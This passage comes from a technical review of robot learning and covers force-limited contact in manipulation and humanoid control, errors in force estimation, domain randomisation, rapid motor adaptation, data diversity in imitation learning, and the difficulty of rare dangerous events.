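Here F is the contact force, F_th the threshold and β a constant. The policy receives both the force and the threshold as inputs, so an operator can change the threshold later without retraining. PAC-ACT also used a force penalty, but FORGE tested its policies on a real arm. It gave the robot a position for the part that was off by up to 5 mm, so that the robot had to search by touch. The comparison method, IndustReal, uses no force readings. The table covers 45 real trials for each combination.

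| Task | FORGE success (%) | IndustReal success (%) | FORGE average peak force (N) | IndustReal average peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 84 | 82 | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Fitting a gear | 98 | 87 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Threading a nut | 69 | 36 | 14.5 | 22.3 |

Gentle contact helped the robot succeed, because hard contact made the parts slip in its gripper. When Noseworthy and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the force readings, the success rate with the peg fell to between 64% and 71%, depending on the controller's stiffness.

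The threshold does not guarantee that the force stays below it. When the team varied the stiffness in a test with a 7.5 N threshold, the average force in each trial stayed low, but brief peaks could still have exceeded the threshold.

Force sensing also helped in a crowded cabinet. Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025), in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, trained an arm to reach among 25 to 28 objects, pick up a red one with a suction cup and pull it out. They set force limits by driving the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until each was damaged, which gave 26 N for the total force and 6 N at any single point on the touch sensors. A trial failed if the robot exceeded the equivalent of either limit for 0.8 seconds, the time a policy needed to react.

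All the policies learned from the same 100 demonstrations, and each attempted the same 40 new arrangements. The team counted a failure to react whenever the force exceeded a limit and the hand then moved less than half a centimetre in 0.8 seconds. The policy with no force input failed to react 412 times. The policy with touch sensors and force estimates from the joints failed to react 22 times, and its success rate was 80% higher in relative terms.

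The figure of 412 counts failures at each time step, ten times a second, so the robot could add several by staying jammed against one object. The comparison also favours force sensing, because the person who gave the demonstrations had watched a force display and reacted to it. The policy without force input had to copy those reactions without the readings that prompted them. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that this policy linked the reactions to irrelevant details of the image. The new arrangements came from the same random procedure as the training scenes, so the test shows the value of force sensing for familiar kinds of clutter rather than under distribution shift.

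### Loads, balance and firm pushes

A robot that yields to every force may be too weak for its job. For example, a hand with a stiffness of 100 N/m would sag by 49 cm under a 5 kg load. A robot that infers force only from its joints may also be unable to distinguish the weight of a box from a person's pull. Margolis and colleagues expect that robots will need to change stiffness with the task, using more to lift a heavy box and less to hand something to a person. The person or software choosing the stiffness can misjudge the situation, so distribution shift could still lead to a stiff arm near a person.

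*ImpedanceMimic* (2026) derives a lower limit on stiffness for tasks that need a certain force. A policy can move its target only so far, so if the stiffness is too low, even the furthest target produces too little torque. In a one-joint example, the limit was 32 newton-metres per radian. A policy with a fixed stiffness below that could not produce the required force, but a policy that also controlled its stiffness could raise it during contact. But letting the policy set its own stiffness is riskier, because a policy that misreads the scene can then make the arm stiff as well as send it to the wrong place.

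The evidence mostly favours yielding. In simulations by Do and colleagues, CompliantWBC succeeded in 98% of trials and the stiff controller in 59%, because the stiff robot resisted each push until it failed. But yielding can make a robot fall. In the CompliantBot study, a controller that repeatedly predicts the robot's motion and plans its motor commands completed 75% of walking trials under a 10 N pull at the wrist. A version that shifted its targets in the direction of the pull yielded much further but completed only 50%. CompliantBot yielded further still and completed every trial, so a robot can yield and keep its balance if it learns to do both together.

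For firm pushes, a robot can control force directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, put force sensors on the wrists of a G1 and trained a policy to output a desired force along with each motion. Their system, FLoRE, shifts the hand's target by

(f + I) / K

where f is the desired force, K is 200 N/m and I is a correction. I grows while the measured force is too low and shrinks while it is too high. In directions with no desired force, the same correction lets the hand give way to a push.

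Using FLoRE, the real robot pushed a heavy wheeled frame, dragged and turned a box, and wiped a whiteboard, succeeding in 24 of 30 attempts. A policy that controlled only position succeeded in 8 of 30, even though it had learned from the same demonstrations and used the same controller. It often failed to move the frame, hovered in front of the whiteboard, or leaned into the box and lost its balance. FLoRE succeeded with the desired force of each hand capped at 25 N, well below the limits for people, so a force cap need not prevent useful pushing if the task needs less force than the cap allows.

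Some tasks need a force limit that changes partway through. FORGE's arm had to close a snap-fit buckle that required 15 N. It started with a limit of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each failed attempt. This closed the buckle in all ten tests, nine times on the third attempt. When the starting positions varied more, starting with a high limit closed it in only six of ten tests, because the part slipped in the gripper. Noseworthy and colleagues note that the arm should press gently until the two halves line up, then push hard.

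CompliantBot does not yet address tasks like these. Li and colleagues did not test it on carrying or assembly, which they note require the robot to maintain contact forces as well as reduce them.

### Errors in the force estimate

Many of these systems infer force from the difference between how the joints moved and how they should have moved. Anything else that changes the motion can look like a push. If a robot is holding a two-kilogram bucket that its model doesn't include, for example, it may estimate an external force of 20 N, and an arm with a stiffness of 100 N/m would give way by 20 cm. A worn motor could cause a similar error.

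Do and colleagues checked their estimator against the true force in 242,000 simulated samples. For forces of 1 to 5 N, the typical estimate was 2.35 times the true force. It was about right between 10 and 25 N, but above 100 N, where an error matters most, it was 0.80 times the true force. The estimated direction was off by 33 degrees for the weakest forces and 19 degrees for the strongest.

A second policy corrects for this by moving each target by up to 5 cm. It reduced the average distance to the ideal position from 3.8 to 2.6 cm, close to the 2.4 cm the first policy reached with the true force. But it learned this correction in simulation, so it may not help with errors the simulator did not produce.

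Direct sensors are more precise. In the cabinet, the touch sensors could detect force changes of about 0.5 N, while the estimate from joint torques needed a change of about 3.3 N. But a controller that relies on a damaged sensor can apply the wrong force. Suppose FLoRE's wrist sensor showed only half the true force. With a desired force of 25 N, the correction I would grow until the sensor showed 25 N, and the hand would then be pressing with 50 N. If the sensor read even lower, the software's 40 N limit on I would stop the force at about 65 N, assuming the hand behaves like the 200 N/m spring in the formula.

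Few of the tests go beyond the forces used in training. CompliantBot was trained with pulls of up to 50 N and also tested at 70 N in simulation. It completed fewer trials at 70 N than at 50 N, but still more than the other methods, including SoftMimic, whose training examples allowed up to 140 N. This is encouraging for stronger pulls, but the test did not cover a change in the robot's own weight or a faulty joint.

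A cap on torque or on the distance to the target doesn't depend on a force estimate, so it can still limit force when the estimate is wrong. But the cap has to be loose enough for the heaviest task the robot is meant to do, so the arm that lifts 5 kg could still press down with 140 N.

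## Training on wider conditions and adapting during operation

A force cap makes a wrong command less harmful. Engineers can also make the policy issue wrong commands less often by training it in more varied conditions or by letting it adjust when conditions change.

### How domain randomisation works

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings during training, in the hope that real-world conditions will fall within the range of variation. Engineers choose which settings to vary and set a range for each. The computer draws new values from these ranges for every simulated episode, and training raises the policy's average reward across episodes. In imitation learning, the policy instead learns to copy demonstrations that the computer generates under each set of values.

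Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, trained a VLA for a two-armed robot on wheels entirely in simulated kitchens. These are some of the quantities they varied:

| Quantity | Variation |
|---|---|
| Object mass | 0.1 to 0.5 kg |
| Static friction of objects | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Gains of the robot's PD controllers | standard deviation of 10% |
| Cabinet height | 85 cm on average, standard deviation of 3 cm |
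| Camera position | standard deviation of 3 cm |
| Camera angle | up to 5 degrees either way |
| Brightness of the light | 0.35 to 2.8 times normal |
| Colour temperature of the light | 2,700 to 9,000 kelvin |
| Mugs, bowls and bottles | 80, 40 and 20 different models |

A 2 kg pan is outside these ranges. In other work the gaps are less obvious. *VIRAL* (2025), which trained a humanoid on camera images, lists image brightness from 0.7 to 2 times normal but table heights only from 65 to 67.75 cm, so a 75 cm dining table would be outside the range. Choosing the ranges is partly guesswork. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, but reports that the ranges were not tuned extensively.

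A policy trained without randomisation can do well in simulation but fail on the real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained and tested without randomisation survived 95% of one set of simulated runs, about as many as a policy trained with it. On the real bicycle, policies trained without it caused strong vibrations and instant falls.

Randomisation works best when the simulator is already accurate. Baik and Lee first adjusted theirs to match recordings of the real robot, which cut the average difference between simulated and real hand positions from 83 to 13 mm. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, recommends the same order for precise tasks, measuring the important dynamics first and then randomising what remains uncertain.

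### Failures outside the range and caution within it

A robot can meet a value beyond its training range, but it can also meet an effect that no setting of the simulator produces. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, showed that changing a simulator's settings is equivalent to leaving them alone and adding an extra torque to the joints:

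τ_total = τ_policy + τ_DR(s; p)

Here s is the robot's state and p is the list of settings. Each new p gives a different function τ_DR, but the simulator's equations fix the family of possible functions. The real difference between the simulator and the robot may lie outside that family however wide the ranges are, for example if the gears' behaviour depends on the direction they last turned. Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque with a small neural network whose weights they draw at random for each episode. On a 100 kg humanoid, this made walking more robust than ordinary randomisation did, both in simulation and on the real robot.

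*HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned in simulation to walk with stiff ankles. Engineers discovered only on hardware that the robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. They then added rough ground to the training.

Training on a wider range of conditions can also make a robot perform worse in easy ones. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points on a dry floor but loses 20 on an oily one because the robot falls, while a careful gait earns 6 on both. If 5% of the training floors are oily, the fast gait averages 8.5 points and training favours it. If 20% are oily, the fast gait averages 4, so the robot learns the careful gait and uses it on dry floors too.

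Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, found both problems with a 19 kg two-legged robot. They trained one policy with loads of up to 3 kg and another with loads of up to 20 kg, then tested both with a 15 kg load in a different simulator. The first policy completed 3% of the ten-second test segments. The second scored 0% because it walked on its knees to stay stable, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure.

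Under the unfamiliar load, the narrowly trained policy produced a typical joint acceleration of 419 rad/s², compared with 103 rad/s² for a policy adapted to the load, and used more than four times as much power. These measurements are better evidence of dangerous motion than a success rate, but they come from simulation and don't include the force of a limb hitting anything.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

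A robot that could tell the two floors apart would walk fast on the dry one and carefully on the oily one. If 20% of floors were oily, it would average 9.2 points, more than with either gait alone. In *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a system that makes this kind of distinction. They used the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot from Unitree.

1. In simulation, an encoder network receives 17 numbers that describe the situation: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local terrain height. It compresses them into eight numbers, z. The walking policy receives z along with the robot's own state, and the two networks train together by reinforcement learning.
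2. A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers. A second network, the adaptation module, therefore learns to estimate z from the last half-second of the robot's states and commands, by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate. As in DAgger, the training data comes from runs in which the module's own imperfect estimates guide the robot.
3. On the real robot, the module updates ẑ ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest value to compute joint targets 100 times a second.

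Lee and colleagues had used joint histories in a similar way a year earlier. Kumar and colleagues found that the estimate need not be physically exact. In simulation, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, while a version that estimated mass, friction and other physical values directly succeeded in 56.5%. Ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in 62.4%, and a policy given the true z succeeded in 76.2%.

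The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and a foam mattress in all five. It could carry 12 kg, its own weight, although the training loads went up to only 6 kg. With the module switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, the robot rarely fell but didn't move forward.

Adaptation takes time, which a falling robot may not have. Kumar and colleagues report that sudden drops on stairs, or rocks that blocked several legs at once, still caused failures. After the robot adapted to the oil, its knee torque settled slightly above its earlier level. They did not test whether the module mistakes a person leaning on the robot for extra weight.

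### Later adaptation methods on real robots

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tested a four-legged robot with extra battery packs on its back or a restricted range of joint movement, with ten trials per condition. A trial counted as a failure if the robot fell or moved so violently that any joint turned faster than 15 radians per second. After a sudden change, the policy without adaptation typically became unstable and fell. The adaptive policy lowered the robot's trunk under a 5 kg load and kept the feet on the ground for longer. It still failed occasionally in the most extreme settings.

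In *GM-Loco* (2026), a humanoid estimates how stiff the ground is as it walks. In simulation, it lifted its feet about 9 cm on firm ground and up to 16 cm on soft sand. On a real pile of loose sand, its feet stayed clear of the surface, but under a comparison policy they repeatedly dragged.

Dai and colleagues' method adapts more slowly but handles conditions further outside the training range. They record about 30 minutes of real movement in the new condition, using 20 different versions of the policy. They train a network on this recording to predict the robot's motion, then use its predictions to train the policy further. The real robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the 15 kg load and in all five on an oily sheet. The original policy had failed every trial in both conditions.

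Dai and colleagues compared their method with RMA only in simulation, using their own version of RMA. With the heavy load, their method completed 97% of the segments and RMA completed 70%. On a slippery floor, their method completed 99% and RMA completed 95%. Their method can't help until the robot has spent half an hour in the condition that makes it fail. Dai and colleagues say their next task is to make data collection safer.

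Distribution shift can also affect the learned predictions. A network trained on recordings from a single policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately. Drawing a fixed total of 40,000 recorded steps from 320 policies instead of one raised the adapted policy's normalised reward from 0.15 to 0.90.

### More demonstrations or more places

In most studies of imitation learning, adding a new condition helps a policy more than adding another recording of an old one. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested this with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 runs on a real robot. Its team recorded people pouring water and positioning a computer mouse in up to 32 places, each with a different object, and tested the policies in eight new places with new objects. Scores rose steadily with the number of places. But with 8, 16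 or 32 places, scores stopped rising after about 50 demonstrations per place. Policies trained on 32 places with 50 demonstrations each succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks.

According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), the developers of π0.5 varied the number of locations in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of samples fixed. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the model trained on 104 came close to one trained on the test homes.

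Diverse pretraining doesn't protect a model from distribution shift once engineers fine-tune it in one room. Baik and Lee fine-tuned the pretrained model π0.5 on 200 demonstrations per task from a mock kitchen. It completed 67.8% of the steps in that kitchen, 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The pantry and home tests used only some of the kitchen's tasks, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. Still, when they rearranged or redecorated the mock kitchen, 200 demonstrations were little better than 50. When they moved the furniture, policies trained on real demonstrations mostly failed to grasp the drawer handle. Baik and Lee's own model, trained only in simulation, completed 54.4% of the steps in the unaltered mock kitchen and held up better elsewhere.

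*CaPtain* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. In the standard LIBERO tasks, each object starts within about 1.4 cm of the same position. Models fine-tuned mostly on these scenes learned to predict the positions from the task's name. Swapping in a different camera image did not change the likelihood of the coordinates they predicted. After training on scenes in which the positions varied by about 15 cm, along with other changes, the models used the image again.

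In simulated tests, *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) found that success rates often did not rise with more demonstrations of the same task, and sometimes fell. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), training on 100 objects instead of 10 raised the success rate on unseen objects from 26.8% to 42.2%, but the gains shrank beyond about 75 objects.

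*MolmoB0T* (2026) found an exception. With 50,000 simulated demonstrations of picking up objects, increasing the number of simulated environments had little effect, but increasing demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 in the same 5,000 environments helped. One possible explanation is that the benefit of new places levels off, since each simulated environment already contained several rooms. Each real-world figure also came from only 30 trials in one workroom, too few to detect a moderate effect. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, calls the advantage of diversity over volume the most consistent finding in the field, but notes that controlled studies remain rare.

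### RoboMD: choosing which failures to train on

If training on new conditions helps more than repeating old ones, engineers need to know which conditions to add. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) train a second policy to find conditions in which a robot arm fails. This policy resembles the adversary that Shi and colleagues used to topple walking robots, but it searches among colours, lighting and objects instead of pushes.

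1. Engineers run the arm's policy under a range of known changes and label each run as a success or a failure.
2. A network converts the camera image and a short description of each run into 512 numbers. Training places runs with the same outcome close together and runs with different outcomes far apart.
3. A reinforcement-learning agent moves through this space of numbers. At each point, it takes the outcome of the nearest recorded run. It earns a reward for finding failures quickly, and less if it repeats itself or strays far from the recorded runs.
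4. The trained agent ranks conditions by how likely they are to cause failure, and engineers fine-tune the arm's policy on data from the worst ones.

The search in the third step needs no new robot runs. The ranking also extends to conditions the agent has not encountered, with an accuracy of 61% to 80% over 21 unseen changes in four simulated tasks. But it depends on the recorded runs, so a change unlike any of them may get a meaningless rank.

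Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned a behaviour-cloned policy for a simulated lifting task:

| Training data added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.9 |
| Three failures, without RoboMD's ranking | 75.4 |
| All failures | 85.5 |
| Failures ranked highest by RoboMD | 92.8 |

According to slides by Sagar and colleagues, the last row used the top three failures. It needed 1.3 GB of data, compared with 9.0 GB for all failures. The paper's table attributes the 85.5% result to all failures, but its text attributes it to randomly selected ones. If the table is right, it is odd that three failures beat the full set, which presumably includes them. The result is encouraging, but it covers one policy and one simulated task, where a failure means an object not lifted rather than a hard collision.

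### Learning from mistakes in use

A deployed robot, like one training with DAgger, reaches states that its demonstrations never covered. But there is still little direct evidence of how much it benefits from encountering them.

Baik and Lee ran their trained policy in simulated rooms from other sources and added 22,000 of these runs to its training data. The runs included badly chosen positions for the robot's base and second attempts at a grasp, which the original planned demonstrations lacked. On the real robot, the added data substantially improved performance on tasks that involved a sink or a drawer, and helped less with pouring. The runs also contained new room layouts, so the gain can't be credited to training on the policy's mistakes alone.

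For a robotic prosthetic arm, *Watch, Learn, Assist* (2026) combined 928 ordinary demonstrations with 48 that showed how to recover from a bad position. The team also recorded more examples of the tasks in which trial versions made the most errors. This shows how developers use failures in practice, but not how much the recovery demonstrations contributed.

Some failures come from bad training demonstrations rather than missing ones. Agia uses influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to a later success or failure, so engineers can remove harmful demonstrations or select more useful ones.

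All of these methods need the failure to happen first, which is acceptable when a robot drops a mug but not when it injures a child. Engineers can rehearse some dangerous situations in simulation or with dummies if they think of them beforehand.

### Whether scale will remove the problem

Larger and more varied datasets have reduced the problem. *MolmoB0T*'s best policy, trained without any real-world data, succeeded in 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place trials in four real environments, more than twice the rate of the strongest comparison model. According to *Physical AI*, Generalist AI has trained models on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The company reports that the models' error on held-out data keeps falling as the dataset grows, at least for models with seven billion parameters or more.

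Error on held-out data is a weak guide to how a robot will behave in a new home. *Data Scaling Laws* found that this error often did not correlate with real-world performance. Progress is also uneven across tasks. *MolmoB0T*'s door-opening policy grasped the handle in four of nine real trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

The last few per cent of performance may require much more data. In the mouse task in *Data Scaling Laws*, training on 32 combinations of place and object gave a measured score of 0.93, and the fitted curve predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations. If the curve continued, 0.999 would take around 90,000. That extends a line fitted to six points far beyond the data, and irreducible errors could make the true number higher.

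Rare events are harder still, because collecting more ordinary work barely samples them. *RoboGene* (2026) notes that large robot datasets favour common objects, scenes and simple skills. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million hours of operation, a dataset of 270,000 hours has only a 24% chance of containing an example. But a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would meet it about 20 times a year.

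A policy can handle some events that were absent from its training. A robot using Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although its training had included no stairs. Larger models and datasets may also help policies handle rare events by analogy with common ones. This ability is hard to measure because 120 trials provide almost no evidence about an event that occurs once in a million hours.

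Higher success rates don't guarantee gentle contact either. *Data Scaling Laws*, *SimVLA* and *MolmoB0T* scored completed tasks or steps, not force. Fan and colleagues found that policies broke safety rules in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones. At those rates, raising success from 30% to 90% would reduce the share of episodes with a violation from 47% to 26%. A policy that never failed would still break a rule in 22% of episodes, unless its training also rewarded gentle contact.
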